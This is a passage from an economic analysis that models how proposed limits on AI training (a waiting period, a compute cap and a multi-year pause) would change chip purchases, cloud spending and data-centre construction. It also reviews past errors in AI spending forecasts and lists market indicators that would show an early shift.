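| Share of world compute covered, percent | 0 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 15 / 20 / 25 | 20 / 25 / 30 |
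| Cut within that share, percent | 0 | 0 / 10 / 20 | 60 / 70 / 75 | 80 / 90 / 100 |
| Part replaced by other uses, percent | Nothing to replace | 100 / 80 / 50 | 90 / 75 / 50 | 75 / 50 / 25 |
| Change in customer demand, first year, percent | 0 / 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 / −3 | +5 / −3 / −10 | 0 / −10 / −20 |
| Months of orders already fixed | 12 / 9 / 6 | 12 / 9 / 6 | 12 / 9 / 6 | 12 / 9 / 6 |

Some of these assumptions are based on an estimate that the five leading developers used 19 to 25 percent of the world's compute for development at the end of 2025. The low value for the cap allows for a law that doesn't cover one of them, and the high value for the pause allows for their growth. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the world's total, their share doubles in two and a half years.

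The cap would cut development by 70 percent if development fell from half of a developer's compute to 15 percent. The cut would be 75 percent if development started at 60 percent, as it does at Anthropic, and about 60 percent if it started at half and there were an auditing error of 6 percentage points. The waiting period covers only research by AI agents, which used between an eighth and a half of Anthropic's development compute in July. The nine months of fixed orders roughly match Anthropic's contracts, which cover about 70 percent of the compute it would buy in the next year if it kept growing at its recent rate.

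Nobody has measured the part replaced or the change in customer demand, so those two rows are guesses. The mild end of the cap's range is positive because a percentage cap lets a developer do more research if it also serves more customers.

### Results for the four cases

With the central values for the cap, the unused capacity is 20 percent × 70 percent × 25 percent, or 3.5 percent. Weaker customer demand takes away another 3 percent, so buyers want 187 units instead of 200 and purchase 107 instead of 120, which is more than the 90 they have to take. In the second year, the reduction from weaker customer demand grows to 6 percent, and buyers want 362 units instead of 400. About 150 of their 187 units survive, so they buy 212 instead of 240.

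The table shows the central result for each case as a change from the baseline, with the range from severe to mild in brackets.

| Case | First-year purchases | Second-year purchases | Two years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 0 percent (−2 to 0) | 0 percent (−3 to 0) | 0 percent (−2 to 0) |
| Waiting period | −2 percent (−7 to 0) | −3 percent (−9 to 0) | −2 percent (−8 to 0) |
| Cap on development | −11 percent (−32 to 0) | −12 percent (−36 to +15) | −11 percent (−35 to +10) |
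| Multi-year pause | −25 percent (−50 to 0) | −42 percent (−84 to −7) | −36 percent (−73 to −4) |

The ranges are wide because one end sets all five inputs to their mild values and the other sets them all to their severe values, and either combination is unlikely. The ranges also overlap a good deal. If customers quickly take over the chips freed by a pause, the pause costs suppliers less than a cap that damages demand, so the type of rule alone doesn't reliably predict the effect on orders.

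Purchases still rise in most of these cases. With a baseline that doubles every year, buyers purchase 60 units in the year before the rule. Under the central pause, they buy 90 in the first year, 139 in the second and 250 in the third. A chipmaker's sales would grow every year, even though third-year purchases are 48 percent below the baseline. Purchases shrink only near the severe end, where they stay at 60 in the first year and fall to 38 in the second.

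To estimate roughly how much spending would fall, we also assume that the two years are 2027 and 2028, that three quarters of the largest cloud companies' spending is for AI, and that this AI spending falls in proportion to chip purchases. With consensus forecasts of the companies' total spending at $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2028, a waiting period would remove about $40 billion over the two years, a cap about $190 billion, and a pause nearly $600 billion.

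Construction reacts later than chip purchases but more strongly. These estimates assume that owners replace only 4 percent of their building capacity a year, also have to double that capacity each year, and cannot change the first year's projects. In the central pause, construction stays at its baseline in the first year and falls 60 percent below it in the second. In the central cap, it falls 18 percent below baseline in the second year.

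### Which input matters most

The next table compares the inputs by changing one at a time across its assumed range, starting from the central case of the cap.

| Input changed | Assumed range | Two-year purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Customer demand, first year | +5 to −10 percent | +7 to −28 percent |
| Part replaced by other uses | 90 to 50 percent | −9 to −16 percent |
| Share of compute covered | 15 to 25 percent | −10 to −12 percent |
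| Cut within that share | 60 to 75 percent | −11 to −12 percent |
| Months of orders already fixed | 12 to 6 | −11 percent at both ends |

Customer demand matters most by a wide margin, partly because its effect doubles in the second year. Without the doubling, the results would span 18 percentage points instead of 35, still well over twice the span for the part replaced. Customers already use more compute than the rule covers, so a modest change in their demand can outweigh a large cut in training.

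The legal details that legislators argue over, such as the exact percentage of a cap, affect total chip orders much less when most of the freed compute is put to other uses than when little of it is. If other uses take up three quarters of the freed compute, total orders fall by only a quarter of any extra cut.

The number of months of orders that buyers can no longer change mainly affects when purchases fall. In the central pause scenario, first-year purchases fall by 35 percent if six months of orders are fixed, and not at all if the whole year is fixed. The two-year total falls by 37 percent in the first case and 35 percent in the second.

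### Uncertainties outside the ranges

The model takes the rule as given, but nobody knows which rule, if any, will come. Suppose a forecaster assumes a 60 percent chance that present rules stay, 25 percent for a waiting period, 12 percent for a cap and 3 percent for a pause. Two-year purchases would then fall by an average of about 3 percent. A lender could use that average across hundreds of loans, but it would mislead the owner of a single training campus, who will probably see almost no effect yet could lose most of the campus's income.

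The forecast also depends on when a law passes. The stock of chips in the example doubles each year, and a delay gives developers time to sign more long contracts. If the leading developers keep growing faster than everyone else, a cap passed in 2029 might also cover a much larger share of the world's compute than the same cap passed in 2027.

Weak enforcement across borders would change where companies build more than how much they buy. If a third of the capped development moved to countries without the rule, the worldwide cut in the central case would shrink from 70 to 47 percent, and two-year purchases would fall by about 10 percent instead of 11. The country with the rule would still lose the development that moved, and the new sites abroad would need their own chips and power.

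Better algorithms could support or reduce demand. If developers under a cap kept finding ways to train good models with less compute, the cap would slow improvements less and demand would hold up. But the same advances reduce the hardware each task needs. So far, total use has grown anyway. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use at data centres built for AI rose 50 percent in 2025.

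The model's greatest weakness is that it ignores prices. It treats a freed chip as fully replaced if customers would not otherwise have had the capacity, whatever they pay for it. But a developer may have to halve its prices to fill the chips, and nobody would order more chips for that income. The model should therefore count as replaced only the compute that customers would use at a price high enough to pay for a new chip. If customers used three quarters of the freed chips but would use only half at such a price, chip purchases over two years under the cap would fall by 16 percent instead of 11.

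The blurred line between training and inference can distort the data used in forecasts. If a developer reported rollouts from an outside company as customer inference, official figures would show a larger cut in training compute than had taken place. An analyst who trusted those figures would expect orders to fall and, if they didn't, might attribute this to strong customer demand.

### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

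A statement such as "a pause would cut chip purchases by 36 percent" compares two worlds that differ only in the pause. In practice, though, governments are most likely to impose strict rules after a serious incident or a leap in what models can do, and either would itself change demand.

In the central case, a pause lowers the capacity buyers want at the end of the second year by 31 percent. If a leap in capability first raises it by 30 percent, which is also an assumption, the two changes together leave it about 10 percent below the old forecast (1.30 × 0.69 ≈ 0.90). Observers could conclude that the pause had little effect, though it removed nearly a third of the capacity buyers would have wanted after the leap. If an incident instead scared buyers into wanting 10 percent less before the pause, the total fall would be 38 percent, and observers would blame the pause for all of it.

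A leap of that kind may not be a remote possibility. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow as fast as their investment. They calculate that the firms' spending plans imply a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. They then examine a two-year period with a 50 percent chance each year of another increase of that size. The 50 percent is an assumption, not evidence that a leap is coming, but the scenarios show how much demand could change for reasons other than regulation.

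The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 raises the same difficulty on a small scale. The three days of sales before the order are a poor baseline, and sales from the weeks after the model's return would include purchases by customers who had been waiting.

Expected rules also change orders before they take effect. If California passed SB 27 and its cap began in April 2027, developers would have a reason to finish training runs and generate data before then, and might rent extra chips to do it. Meanwhile, lenders could refuse to finance campuses that would open after that date. If buyers under the central cap bought 10 of their 107 units in the year before the rule, first-year purchases would be 19 percent below the baseline instead of 11, but the additional drop would come from buying those units earlier, not from buying fewer overall.

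The baseline may already include some expected regulation, because it has been hard to find a forecaster since September 2026 who had not heard of the proposals. If analysts put a 10 percent chance on a pause, their average forecast is about 4 percent lower than it would be without that risk. Subtracting the full effect of a pause from such a forecast counts part of that effect twice.

### How past forecasts compared with outcomes

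Analysts have underestimated AI spending. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their consensus implied that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would grow about 20 percent during the year. It grew by more than 50 percent each time, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Vanguard's totals put the growth at 56 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025.

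Forecasts for 2026 missed by more. In *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, an investor's note apparently written in autumn 2025, Barton reports a consensus of $518 billion, up 65 percent from the start of the year, which implies an earlier forecast of about $314 billion.

| Forecast | Made | Forecast value | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' spending growth in 2024, consensus | Start of 2024 | About 20 percent | 56 percent |
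| Cloud companies' spending growth in 2025, consensus | Start of 2025 | About 20 percent | 73 percent |
| Cloud companies' spending in 2026, consensus | Start of 2025 | About $314 billion | $777 billion |
| Cloud companies' spending in 2026, consensus | December 2025 | $527 billion | $777 billion |
| Five companies' spending, first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI | February 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion |
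| World data-centre investment in 2025, IEA | November 2025 | $580 billion | $565 billion |

Estimated spending in 2026 was 47 percent above the consensus forecast made about a year earlier, and about two and a half times the forecast made two years earlier. The 2026 estimate still includes a forecast for the last quarter, and the groups of companies may differ slightly from row to row, but these problems are far too small to explain the gaps.

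A longer-term bank forecast was no more accurate. TechRadar reported that it projected $1.15 trillion in spending by the large cloud companies up to 2027, but by Vanguard's figures they will have spent $1.19 trillion in 2025 and 2026 alone.

Epoch AI's quarterly projection was off by less than 1 percent, but Epoch AI made it when the quarter was already half over. The IEA's figure for 2025 investment, which Argus Media reported, also came late in that year. Better evidence for Epoch AI's method is that its extrapolation for all of 2026, $770 billion, looks about right, whereas companies and analysts had expected slower growth. Extrapolation does well while a trend lasts, so it would do worst in the first year of a strict rule, when a forecast would be most useful.

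Forecasts of electricity use have been steadier. The IEA found that data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, in line with its projections. Its projection for 2030 rose only from 950 to about 1,000 terawatt-hours between April and November 2026. Electricity use changes slowly because it depends on all the data centres already running, including non-AI ones, and connecting new ones to the grid takes years. But the projection that matters for new power plants is the one for 2030, which nobody can check yet.

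All the large errors were underestimates, but it would be risky to correct for them by raising every forecast. The errors come from a few years of one boom, and none of those years included a limit on training. Spending can also fall, as the cloud companies' did by 3 percent in 2023. The errors are also several times larger than the 11 percent effect of the central cap. If a cap took effect and spending came in 11 percent below the consensus, no one could tell from that number alone whether the cap or an ordinary forecasting error was responsible.

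### Figures that would show a shift early

Some published figures react within days and others only after a year or more.

| Figure | How often it appears | Early sign of a limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | Daily to monthly | Large training clusters and older chips lose value first |
| Memory prices and imports of chipmaking machines | Monthly | Both weaken as chipmakers plan for fewer orders |
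| Lease and purchase commitments | Quarterly | New commitments slow while payments on old ones continue |
| Spending forecasts for the next year | Quarterly | Companies lower them or stop raising them |
| AI chip sales | Quarterly | Growth slows after existing orders run out |
| Data-centre electricity use | Yearly | Too slow to serve as a warning |

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) includes several of these indicators in a dashboard for the United States, which tracks imports of chipmaking equipment into Taiwan and South Korea, surveys of purchasing managers, import prices, memory prices and chip rents. In August all of them were near the top of their range since 2022. By late November chip rents had fallen sharply, even though there was no limit on training.

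Comparing rents for different types of computing capacity helps show whether a fall in rents comes from a limit on training or from weaker customer demand. A limit on training should affect rents for large clusters and older chips most, while weaker customer demand should also lower rents for inference.

Lease commitments reflect companies' decisions about later years. Meta's obligations for future data-centre leases rose from $183 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. If companies expected a rule to last, it would probably affect these commitments before it affected chip deliveries. One quarter of slower signing would be weak evidence of such an effect, though, because a few very large leases account for much of the total.

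Changes in how spending is classified can be mistaken for changes in demand. In a statement that Fitzgerald quotes, Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital-spending forecast to about $175 billion because more of its leases would count as operating leases, which the measure excludes, but its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. To avoid such problems, Epoch AI takes cash spending and new finance leases from company filings, but a shift to operating leases would lower that measure too.

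Forecasters can also track access to financing. Epoch AI found in June that the five largest cloud companies' spending on property and equipment was growing 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23 percent. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Lenders may react to an expected rule before customers do, so interest rates on data-centre loans could rise before any fall in orders. To isolate that effect, forecasters would have to subtract general interest rates.

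Planned sites are a less reliable guide. Citing the IEA's outlook, 界面新闻 reports that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about Britain's peak demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical site at $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate the projects would cost $1.9 trillion, nearly half of all the investment the IEA expects by 2030. Developers will not build all of them whatever the rules, so cancellations alone are weak evidence of regulation's effect. Cancelled chip orders or grid connections for sites already under construction would be stronger evidence.

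The most direct indicator would be regular reports on how developers divide their compute by purpose. Anthropic's figures for one week in July are the closest anyone has come. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would make companies publish audited totals, but only after the rule took effect, so there would be no earlier figures to compare them with.
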